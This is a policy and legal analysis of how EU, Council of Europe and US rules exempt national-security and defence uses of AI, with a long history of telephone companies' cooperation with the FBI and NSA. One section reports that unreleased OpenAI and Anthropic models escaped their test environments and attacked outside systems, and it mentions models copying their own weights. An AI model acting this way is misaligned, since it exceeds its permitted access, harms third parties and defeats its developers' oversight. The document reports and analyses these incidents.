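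Vogiatzoglou concludes that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with this case law because the exclusion covers private companies as well as the state. Court rulings on the treaties rank above ordinary legislation, so on this view a future judgment could bring private contractors back under the Act.

But the 2020 judgments interpreted a different law. The exclusion in the EU's electronic privacy directive covers "activities of the State", so the court could leave private companies outside the exclusion, whereas the AI Act's exclusion expressly covers every type of entity. The judgments also stop governments from using the treaty to escape existing EU rules, but they do not oblige the EU to regulate every company that works for an intelligence agency. Prabu and Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), who want strict limits on the exclusion, leave open whether rulings about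 electronic communications extend to AI.

The drafting history also favours the member states. ECNL (2022) criticised a compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the Council, the body that represents national governments. The text left unclear whether the Act would cover a company that developed a system on its own initiative to sell to member states for military purposes only. The final wording refers to any type of entity, which suggests that the Act does not cover such a company. Vogiatzoglou notes that governments tried to add almost the same clause to a proposed privacy regulation in 2021. *First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a commentary in French, finds that the final Act clearly followed the Council's position on strengthening the exclusion.

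The purpose clause would probably survive a challenge, at least for systems that really are exclusive to defence. The judgments matter more for the competence clause, because under them a government cannot widen it just by asserting that something is a security matter. The judgments also keep data protection law in force, so a company that processes personal data for an intelligence agency may have duties under the EU's privacy rules even if it has none under the AI Act.

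Governments sometimes make weak claims of national security. In 2018, Spain refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, partly on national security grounds. Its Supreme Court ordered access in 2025. The case did not involve the AI Act, but it suggests how long correcting such a claim can take.

The line between national security and public security causes more everyday difficulty, because the Act covers policing, and terrorism can fall into either category. The Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. A company cannot easily apply that test when it puts a product on sale, because no one yet knows which threats a customer will face.

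### The dispute over hacking during model tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their isolated test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had a similar incident, and around the start of September it emerged that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website. MLex (2026) reported a dispute over whether paragraph 8 puts such events outside the Act because they happened during testing.

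The exception for real-world testing fits this case poorly because these models escaped from a controlled trial. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial.

The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, "might constitute market placement", which would end the testing exclusion. Its guidelines count a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An attack on a German website could meet the second condition. Pistillo argues that a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into a system for its own use, because it puts that system into service. This argument is weaker for American laboratories,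 because the definition of putting into service requires use "in the Union". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

The Commission's view of a model's lifecycle may give it a stronger argument. If an unreleased version is a further development of a model already on sale in Europe, the guidelines treat both as a single model that is already on the market. This would not apply to a model from a new training run.

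If the Act does apply, the incidents would probably be reportable. The AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control, as serious incidents. Under California's definition, most hacking is reportable only if it causes far more harm.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called the Commission's case-by-case approach "not enough for legal certainty" and said the law would need updating if the exemption did cover escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act could not leave a model unregulated once it starts operating in the real world. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell thought the law inadequate for frontier models and said the AI Office could not restrict a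 model in the European market. The Commission's guidelines contradict his last point by listing recall among the measures it can request.

The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the affair as the first test of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November. The Commission's answer on whether internal testing can put a model on the market will also matter for security testing. If it can, a developer could owe duties on a model that only its own staff and a government laboratory have used.

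### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed the treaty that month. Article 3(2) lets countries exempt activities related to protecting their national security interests, and a separate paragraph excludes national defence altogether.

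The treaty's security clause is broader than the EU's in that an activity need only be "related to" national security interests, so a country can invoke it for a system that also has civilian uses. But the country must still act consistently with international human rights law and respect its democratic institutions, which the EU's purpose clause does not require. Vogiatzoglou finds the treaty's clause hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main treaty, has no general exclusion for national security, and adds that the states remain bound by that convention when they use AI.

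The treaty's research exclusion is closer to what Lagodinsky wants. It covers systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under that wording, only the potential effect of an escape would matter, not its cause. But the treaty binds governments, so it would affect developers only through the national laws that implement it.

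## Why do the exemptions exist, and what governs AI on the defence side?

Legislators in the United States and Europe exempted security work on the understanding that governments control it in other ways. Supporters of the exemptions point to secrecy, speed and the value of a single chain of command. In the United States, the Constitution would protect some federal work from state laws even if those laws had no exemptions. But the supporters' case depends partly on the other controls, and in 2026 the White House cancelled some of them and ordered the Pentagon to rewrite another.

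### The case for the exemptions

Suppose a developer adapts a model to translate messages that an intelligence agency intercepts. The list of languages in the developer's transparency report would reveal to foreign governments whose messages the agency reads. Even a redacted report would show that a new model exists, and every office that held an unredacted copy would be another target for spies. State emergency and finance departments have little experience guarding military secrets.

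President Trump made the official case for speed in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order to the defence and intelligence agencies signed on 5 June. He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and accused rival countries of using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. If he is right about the rivals, a rule that delays only American agencies could give them an advantage. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

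Supporters also want one set of military rules in place of many civilian ones. Armed forces already work under the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and their commanders' orders. A law that treats mass casualties as a failure gives the designers of an autonomous weapon little guidance. State laws also differ. A developer supporting one military system at bases in California and Illinois would face two deadlines for incident reports and, from 2028, an auditor in only one state. Voters in every state elect the president and Congress who control the military, so supporters think no single state's legislature should set terms for it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a Pentagon statement that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool.

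These arguments do not justify every exemption equally. The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold a report, but not to skip testing or leave a model's weights unprotected. The argument from speed is weak under the current state laws, because none of them makes a developer wait for approval before delivering a model. The argument for a single set of rules is the most general, but its strength depends on how good the military rules are.

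Exemptions may also protect defence agencies less than legislators expect. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) identifies three ways in which civilian rules can still affect them:

- **The market.** Civilian rules influence which products companies build, and defence agencies buy many of the same products. If a law led developers to drop a capability, the Pentagon might have nobody to buy it from.
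- **The courts.** Judges may interpret civilian law in ways that restrict security work. The EU's 2020 judgments on communications data did this for intelligence agencies.
- **Cost.** Developers that serve both markets may pass on the cost and legal risk of compliance.

The think tank concludes that defence officials should take part in debates about civilian rules, since relying on exemptions is "likely to prove ineffective at best". This does not mean the exemptions should be wider, because civilian rules can also benefit defence agencies. A developer that secures a commercial model's weights to comply with California's rules also secures the model from which it builds a defence version.

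### What the Constitution already protects

Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. The Supreme Court applied the rule against discrimination in *United States v. Washington* (2022). Washington State had made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to claim compensation for illness. The Court unanimously struck down the law because it singled out federal contractors and so imposed costs on the government that other employers did not bear.

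A state can also interfere too much with federal operations even if it regulates only private companies. California banned private detention centres, including those the GEO Group, a prison company, ran for federal immigration authorities. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found the ban probably unconstitutional as applied to those centres. The ban would have overridden the federal government's decision to use contractors, and so given California control over a federal operation.

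Neutral rules are more likely to survive. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let the state require out-of-state liquor suppliers to report their shipments to military bases and label the bottles, over the federal government's objections. That case is the closest of the three to SB 53, which also requires private suppliers to file reports. SB 53 covers companies based on computing power and revenue, regardless of who their customers are, so a claim of discrimination would be weak.

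Contractors also have some protection. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a contractor was not liable for damage it caused by doing what the government had validly authorised. A developer could try to use this defence if an agency ordered it to remove a safeguard, but not if it carelessly let someone steal the model.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not open the escape hatch. The Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a developer a reason to tell its military customer about a model's dangers,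 but no reason to tell a state government.

The Supreme Court limited the value of the *Yearsley* defence in February 2026, in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*. People held at a GEO immigration centre in Colorado had sued the company, saying it had forced them to work. FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* notes that the federal government supported the detainees against its own contractor. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, so a contractor cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects it. A developer whose *Yearsley* defence was rejected in a case brought by a state attorney general or a dismissed employee would therefore have to go through the rest of the case, including any exchange of evidence, before it could appeal. *Yearsley* and *Boyle* both arose from claims for damages, and it is less certain that either would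 block a civil penalty under a safety law.

Judges have not yet applied any of these cases to a frontier AI law. The table gives the most likely results if SB 53 had no exemptions and California tried to enforce it against federal work.

| Duty under SB 53 | Likely result without an exemption |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on a classified model | Fails, because federal law forbids the disclosure |
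| Publish a report that only an ordinary confidentiality term forbids | Uncertain, because a contract term is not itself federal law |
| Keep a safeguard that the agency has ordered the developer to remove | Probably fails for that version of the model |
| Assess catastrophic risk and protect model weights | Probably survives, unless it obstructs the agency's work |
| Report unclassified incidents to the state | Probably survives, like North Dakota's reporting rule |
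| Avoid false or misleading public statements | Probably survives |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Probably survives, except where an employee reveals classified information |

On this reading, the strict-conflict clause makes little difference to classified work, which federal law would protect anyway. It matters most for unclassified contracts, where it lets a confidentiality term override state law when the term might not otherwise do so.

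The doctrine also limits how states can close the gaps. A rule requiring extra reports only from developers with federal contracts would resemble the Hanford law. If New York's regulator wanted to know when a contract had led a developer to withhold a report, it would be safer asking about contracts with all customers, not just the federal government.

### The rules for military and intelligence AI

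The best-known American rule on military AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order first issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons.

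The directive covers only part of what a frontier model might do for the Pentagon. It excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to a model that conducts cyberattacks or analyses intelligence. The state laws exclude lawful federal activity, so neither they nor the directive address the risk of a model carrying out a cyberattack for the military.

Even where the directive applies, outsiders cannot easily tell how the Pentagon uses it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the current version for still allowing waivers of the senior reviews and leaving important terms ambiguous. When DefenseScoop asked about the reviews for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a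 legislative provision under which the defence secretary would have to tell Congress, but not the public, about each waiver within 30 days.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid rewrite would shorten testing and weaken human judgment over the use of force. In late July the update was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which argued for tighter definitions. The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without publishing it.

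A broader set of rules lasted less than 20 months. In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, and the White House published a framework with it that prohibited a short list of uses, including some in the nuclear firing chain, and listed "high-impact" uses that needed more oversight. Agencies had to follow minimum practices such as assessing risks before deployment. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC objects that the replacement tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little information on how.

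Civilian agencies follow separate instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its current memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum excludes national security systems, as did its 2024 predecessor. That term covers classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or military command, but not routine administration, so an unclassified Pentagon payroll system would still fall under the civilian rules.

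NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems, also due by 3 September. The policy should be as consistent as possible with civilian requirements such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* was stricter about cybersecurity that month, setting requirements for national security systems that must equal or exceed the civilian ones. NSPM-11 sets no such minimum for the AI policy. Neither that policy nor any replacement for the prohibited uses of 2024 appears to be public.

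The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy concentrates on adoption. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The department's dispute with Anthropic began over safeguards that this policy would have removed.

| Rule | Status | What is public | Who can enforce it |
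|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text is the latest public version; rewrite ordered | The text, but not reviews of particular weapons | Pentagon leaders |
| October 2024 memorandum and framework | Rescinded 5 June 2026 | All but a classified annex | Nobody |
| Budget office memorandum M-25-21 | In force; excludes national security systems | The text | Budget office and agency heads |
| Pentagon AI strategy | In force since January 2026 | The text | Defence secretary, through contracts |
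| NSPM-11 | In force since 5 June 2026 | All but a planned classified annex | President and agency heads |
| New AI policy for national security systems | Due 3 September 2026; no known public version | Unknown | Probably agency heads |

Inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate whether agencies follow these rules, but people affected by a breach cannot sue under them. NSPM-11 expressly creates no right enforceable in court.

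The memorandum's one penalty against companies requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the penalty as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A developer that found a dangerous flaw might therefore need the agency's permission to withdraw the defence version, whatever its published framework promised.

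### Critics of separate rules

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union rejected the two-tier approach in *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* (Just Security, 2023). They wanted security agencies to follow the same basic standards as the rest of the government, with narrow, public modifications where a specific security need justified them. They also asked Congress to create an independent body modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes.

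Their evidence came mostly from the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. In 2017 the department's inspector general found that it had not measured whether five pilot programmes for monitoring social media worked. Patel and Toomey also cited six reported cases in which police use of facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of Black people. These cases concern discrimination and surveillance, which frontier AI laws do not cover, so they are weak evidence of whether a military agency would mishandle a dangerous model. They do show that security agencies have used AI tools without basic checks.

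The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, made a similar argument to the budget office in December 2023, while the office was drafting its first AI memorandum. In *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance*, it asked the office to drop the blanket exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems, and to tighten and supervise waivers. The office kept the exclusion for national security systems.

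Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told a House subcommittee that combining government secrecy with companies' trade secrecy would keep information about training data, uses and errors from plaintiffs and independent auditors (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). He argued that Congress should step in when the military tries to override a company's safeguards.

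The critics are right that the military rules are a poor substitute for civilian law, at least in their present form. Supporters of exemptions can reasonably reply that no public court or state office could supervise a classified operation, but that does not justify letting a president cancel the rules with one signature or having no independent reviewer with a security clearance. An independent board would be only a partial answer, since President Trump dismissed three members of the privacy board in January 2025 and left it without a quorum.

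In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's review process into statute, so that a president could not cancel it by memorandum. Liang reports that the bill would also require that operators be able to intervene in or stop an autonomous weapon, and would require records of how the system chose its targets and a store of data on failures and near misses. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the systems, though the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

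The House version tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department. By mid-October the bill had passed the full House but had only cleared committee in the Senate, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. As Liang describes them, neither version would give state regulators or the public any part in enforcement.

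## What happened when telephone companies cooperated with intelligence agencies?

American telephone companies have long been in the position frontier developers are now entering, where the law requires them to protect the public and security agencies want their help. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) forbids phone and internet companies from giving the government their customers' communications or calling records unless an exception applies. Congress included several exceptions for security and emergency work in the same part of federal law.

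| Provision | What it allows | Who decides that it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure, 18 U.S.C. 2702 | A company may volunteer records when someone is in danger of death or serious injury | The company, in good faith |
| National security letter, 18 U.S.C. 2709 | The FBI may demand subscriber and billing records | A senior FBI official |
| Certified assistance, 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(a)(ii) | A company may help with surveillance without a warrant, and nobody may sue it for doing so | The attorney general or another authorised official, in writing |
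| Foreign intelligence carve-out, 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(f) | The privacy statutes do not affect some government collection of foreign intelligence from international communications | The government's own lawyers |

None of these provisions requires a judge to approve a disclosure beforehand. The carve-out excludes "electronic surveillance" as defined in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which requires a secret court's approval for most intelligence wiretapping inside the United States. Calling records often fall outside that definition, so the carve-out can cover them.

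The FBI used national security letters far more after the Patriot Act of 2001. Before the Act, the FBI could request a customer's records only if it had specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. Afterwards the records only had to be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, and the heads of all 56 field offices could sign the letters. The Justice Department's Inspector General told Congress that requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004 (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, 2007). That count was too low, since case files in four field offices held 22 per cent more requests than the FBI's database showed.

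### The FBI's exigent letters

One FBI unit obtained phone records without the senior signature and paperwork that national security letters required. After the attacks of September 2001, a phone company placed one of its fraud analysts in the FBI's New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. The analyst at first supplied records in response to grand jury subpoenas, but later also accepted FBI letters that only promised a subpoena.

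In 2003 some of the New York staff moved to headquarters to help set up the Communications Analysis Unit and brought the form letter with them. Employees of three phone companies moved into the unit's offices, where they could search their employers' databases on request. According to the ACLU, the companies' contracts with the FBI promised "near real-time servicing".

Most of the letters cited "exigent circumstances" and told the company that the FBI had already submitted subpoena requests to federal prosecutors. Usually it had not, and many of the letters did not concern an emergency. No FBI lawyer or supervisor had to review them. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (2010) reports at least 722 letters from the headquarters unit between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Fine's 2007 report had counted 739 letters and about 3,000 numbers, so the 2010 figures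 are a recount, not additional letters.

The company employees sometimes wrote the letters themselves and gave them to FBI staff to sign. Often FBI staff asked for records without a letter, by email, by phone, in person or on post-it notes. Fine traced such requests for at least 3,500 numbers but could not make a full count because the FBI kept poor records. Employees also gave what both sides called "sneak peeks", looking up a number and describing the calls to an agent or turning the screen so the agent could read it. A senior counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room".

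ECPA's emergency exception could not have covered most of this, because it depends on the company believing that someone's life or safety is at risk. The FBI used sneak peeks in routine work, including fugitive cases and investigations of leaks to the press. In three leak investigations, the FBI sought reporters' phone records without the attorney general's approval, and it got them in two. In one case, the reporters' records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years. Fine's staff also checked 37 applications to the secret court and found five false statements about how the FBI had obtained phone records.

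FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but did not stop them. About a year later, they told the unit to revise the wording and continue. In 2006, after the Inspector General began asking questions, the FBI issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records it already had, some for more than three years. ECPA does not allow retroactive demands, and the FBI did not disclose in any of the 11 that it already held the records.

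Fine's office published its findings in three reports:

- The March 2007 report, on national security letters from 2003 to 2005, revealed the exigent letters.
- The March 2008 report covered 2006, when the FBI made 49,425 requests through national security letters, and reviewed the FBI's first repairs.
- The January 2010 report examined the exigent letters and informal requests in detail, and held every level of the FBI partly responsible.

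The ACLU called the practice an intentional violation of the statute. Fine testified in 2007 that the FBI had misused national security letters because of carelessness, confusion and lack of training, and that it could usually have obtained the same records properly. His later findings make that explanation hard to accept for the exigent letters. Staff signed letters that referred to subpoenas they knew nobody had requested, and they told Fine's investigators that they had inherited the practice or that the companies accepted the letters.

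The Electronic Communications Privacy Act's ban on disclosure applies to the telephone company, not the FBI. But the Inspector General reviews the Justice Department, so his recommendations went to the FBI. Customers did not know they had grounds to sue. The FBI stopped using exigent letters, trained its staff, moved the telephone company employees out of its offices and deleted the records for nearly 20 per cent of the affected numbers.

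### The secret legal opinion of 2010

When the FBI read a draft of the third report, it argued that the law had all along allowed companies to hand over certain call records voluntarily, without legal process or an emergency. The FBI had never relied on this argument while it was collecting the records. It asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch binding legal advice, and in January 2010 the office agreed that the argument was right in certain circumstances.

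Fine could not publicly name the provision. The digital rights group EFF, which sued to obtain the opinion, believes it is the foreign intelligence carve-out in section 2511(2)(f). If so, the exemption had been in the statute for decades before the FBI used it to defend collecting phone records.

In January 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Justice Department could keep the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion secret. The court treated it as confidential advice because the office cannot make policy for the FBI and the FBI had not publicly adopted its reasoning. The FBI had told Fine that it did not intend to use the full authority and would brief Congress before changing its policy on national security letters. There is no public evidence that it has used the authority since. But customers cannot learn from the published law all the circumstances in which a phone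 company may volunteer calling records to the FBI.

### Warrantless wiretapping and immunity after the fact

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that President George W. Bush had let the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept Americans' international communications without court orders since October 2001. The agency needed the phone companies, which owned the cables. In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, provided the main evidence, documents about equipment that sent copies of internet traffic to a locked room in the company's San Francisco building.

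The government intervened and asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss the case, arguing that it would expose state secrets. Walker refused in July 2006. He reasoned that officials had already discussed the surveillance in public, and that AT&T could not seriously claim that a reasonable company would have thought the alleged dragnet legal. Dozens of similar suits followed.

Section 2511 already barred suits over certified assistance, so AT&T should not have needed new protection if it had a certificate. But the company could not produce one in court, because the government would neither confirm nor deny that one existed. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in October 2007 that in all but one of its letters to companies, the government said the president had authorised the programme and the attorney general had found it lawful. The remaining letter cited only the White House counsel, so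 a company that relied on it might have failed the statute's test.

Congress settled the matter in July 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act, which passed the House 293 to 129 and the Senate 69 to 28. A court had to dismiss a suit against a phone company if the attorney general certified one of several grounds, for example that the company had not helped at all, or that it had acted on a written request describing the programme as lawful and authorised by the president. The judge could review only whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, and could not reveal which ground the attorney general had relied on if that would harm national security. Customers whose suits failed might therefore never learn whether their phone company had taken part.

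Walker dismissed the cases in 2009. The customers appealed, arguing that Congress had let the attorney general decide their lawsuits, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in December 2011. It held that Congress had given the attorney general a clear enough standard to apply, and noted that customers could still sue the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. EFF sued the government in *Jewel v. NSA* and lost in 2021, after 13 years, because the plaintiffs could not prove without secret evidence that the NSA had intercepted their messages. Neither the customers' lawsuits nor *Jewel* produced a ruling on whether the companies had broken the law.

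Supporters of immunity argued that companies that had acted in good faith after September 2001 should not have to pay damages for the government's legal mistakes, and that they would refuse to help next time if they did. That argument is fair for companies that had a letter from the attorney general, but much weaker for a company that had the wrong letter, because the old law had given companies a strong reason to insist on the right one.

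This leak is not one of the five kinds set out at the start. The duty was in force when the companies allegedly broke it, and Congress cancelled the legal consequences seven years after the programme began.

### The bulk telephone records programme

The NSA also collected records of Americans' domestic calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls but not their content. From May 2006 the secret FISA court approved this under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

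The government conceded that almost all the records concerned people with no link to terrorism. It argued that the whole collection was still relevant because analysts could not know in advance which records would connect a known suspect to an unknown one, so they needed to search all of them. The court accepted this, but did not publish an opinion explaining why until September 2013, three months after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of its orders to the press. No company that received such an order had challenged it.

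The court's rules allowed analysts to search phone records only by starting from numbers they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been comparing incoming records every day with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that test. The court then required its own approval for each search, and lifted that requirement later that year.

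In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found by three votes to two that section 215 did not authorise the programme. Its majority gave several reasons:

- The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them.
- If every call record in the country was relevant, the word limited nothing.
- The orders made companies hand over new records every day, which the statute did not provide for.
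- The statute let the FBI obtain records, but the records went to the NSA.

The majority also found that the programme violated ECPA, because the Act lists when a company may give records to the government and does not include section 215 orders. The two dissenters thought the government's reading was reasonable and pointed out that judges had repeatedly approved it. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

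The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reached the same legal conclusion in *ACLU v. Clapper* in May 2015, calling the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". It did not order the programme to stop, because section 215 was about to expire and Congress was debating a replacement. The USA Freedom Act became law in June 2015 and ended bulk collection that November. From then on, companies kept their own records, and the NSA needed a court order based on a specific search term, such as a phone number, to get them.

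The reformed system also had problems. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had received under the new law because companies had sent some it had no authority to hold. It later stopped using the system, and its legal authority for the system expired in March 2020.

### Section 702

The FISA Amendments Act created Section 702, which let agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, instead of relying on voluntary help. The FISA court approved the targeting and privacy procedures once a year, but not individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from those targets, and some of the data reaches allied governments.

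The main dispute is over searching this data for Americans without a warrant. The FISA court found "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI, whose staff made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for protesters and donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI tightened its rules, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Judges disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant. According to Brookings, a 2019 Second Circuit opinion and a December 2024 district court ruling support the argument that it does, which the FISA court has rejected.

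Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024 and widened the range of companies it covers. The old definition was limited mainly to firms that provide communications or data storage services. The new one adds any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for some, such as hotels, homes and restaurants. It could cover a landlord or a maintenance contractor with a key to the server room. The government wanted the change because the FISA court had ruled that one company, which the *New York Times* identified as a data centre, fell outside the old definition. The senators who defended the new wording promised to narrow it later, and a bill introduced in this Congress would do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

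Section 702 has since expired. Congress passed a six-week extension on 30 April 2026, by 261 votes to 111 in the House (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The House failed to pass another on 11 June (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law was repealed automatically the next day. Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence community temporarily, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

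Collection continued anyway, because the FISA court had approved a new one-year certification on 17 March and the repealed law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The law also preserves the companies' immunity. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo refused in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, and the court ordered it to comply, according to the Brennan Center. The Washington Examiner's *Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite FISA lapse* quoted an unnamed House Republican who complained that the companies' cooperation had made it harder to renew the law by removing the urgency.

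The March ruling remains secret. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the court had found "major compliance problems", and CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department was appealing because the ruling barred certain tools for analysing communications. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat asked for the opinion to be published within 15 days, but it had not been released by early December.

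Supporters of Section 702 hope to revive it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that after January "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). If Congress does nothing by 17 March 2027, agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target whose messages they want from an American company. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if needed.

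The oversight board has played little part in this debate. Before the 2024 renewal, its majority recommended requiring the FISA court's approval for searches for information about Americans, but Congress rejected the idea. Since the dismissals of January 2025, the board has had too few members to adopt a report. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

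### What worked as a check

| Practice | Began | How the public found out | What curbed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exigent letters | 2001 in New York, 2003 at headquarters | Inspector General's report, March 2007 | The same report |
| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | *New York Times*, December 2005 | A move to FISA court orders in January 2007 |
| Bulk telephone records | October 2001; under court orders from 2006 | Snowden's leak, June 2013 | USA Freedom Act, 2015 |
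| Improper FBI searches of Section 702 data | By 2020 | Declassified court opinions | New FBI rules, then the 2024 law |

The Inspector General was the most effective at finding abuses without a leak. In 2006 Congress ordered his office to look for improper use of national security letters, and his staff could read the case files. The whole FBI had identified 26 possible violations of its own in three years, while his staff found 22 more in 77 files from four offices. The practice still ran for about four years at headquarters before his first report. He could not order the FBI to do anything, so he stopped the practice mainly by embarrassing the bureau.

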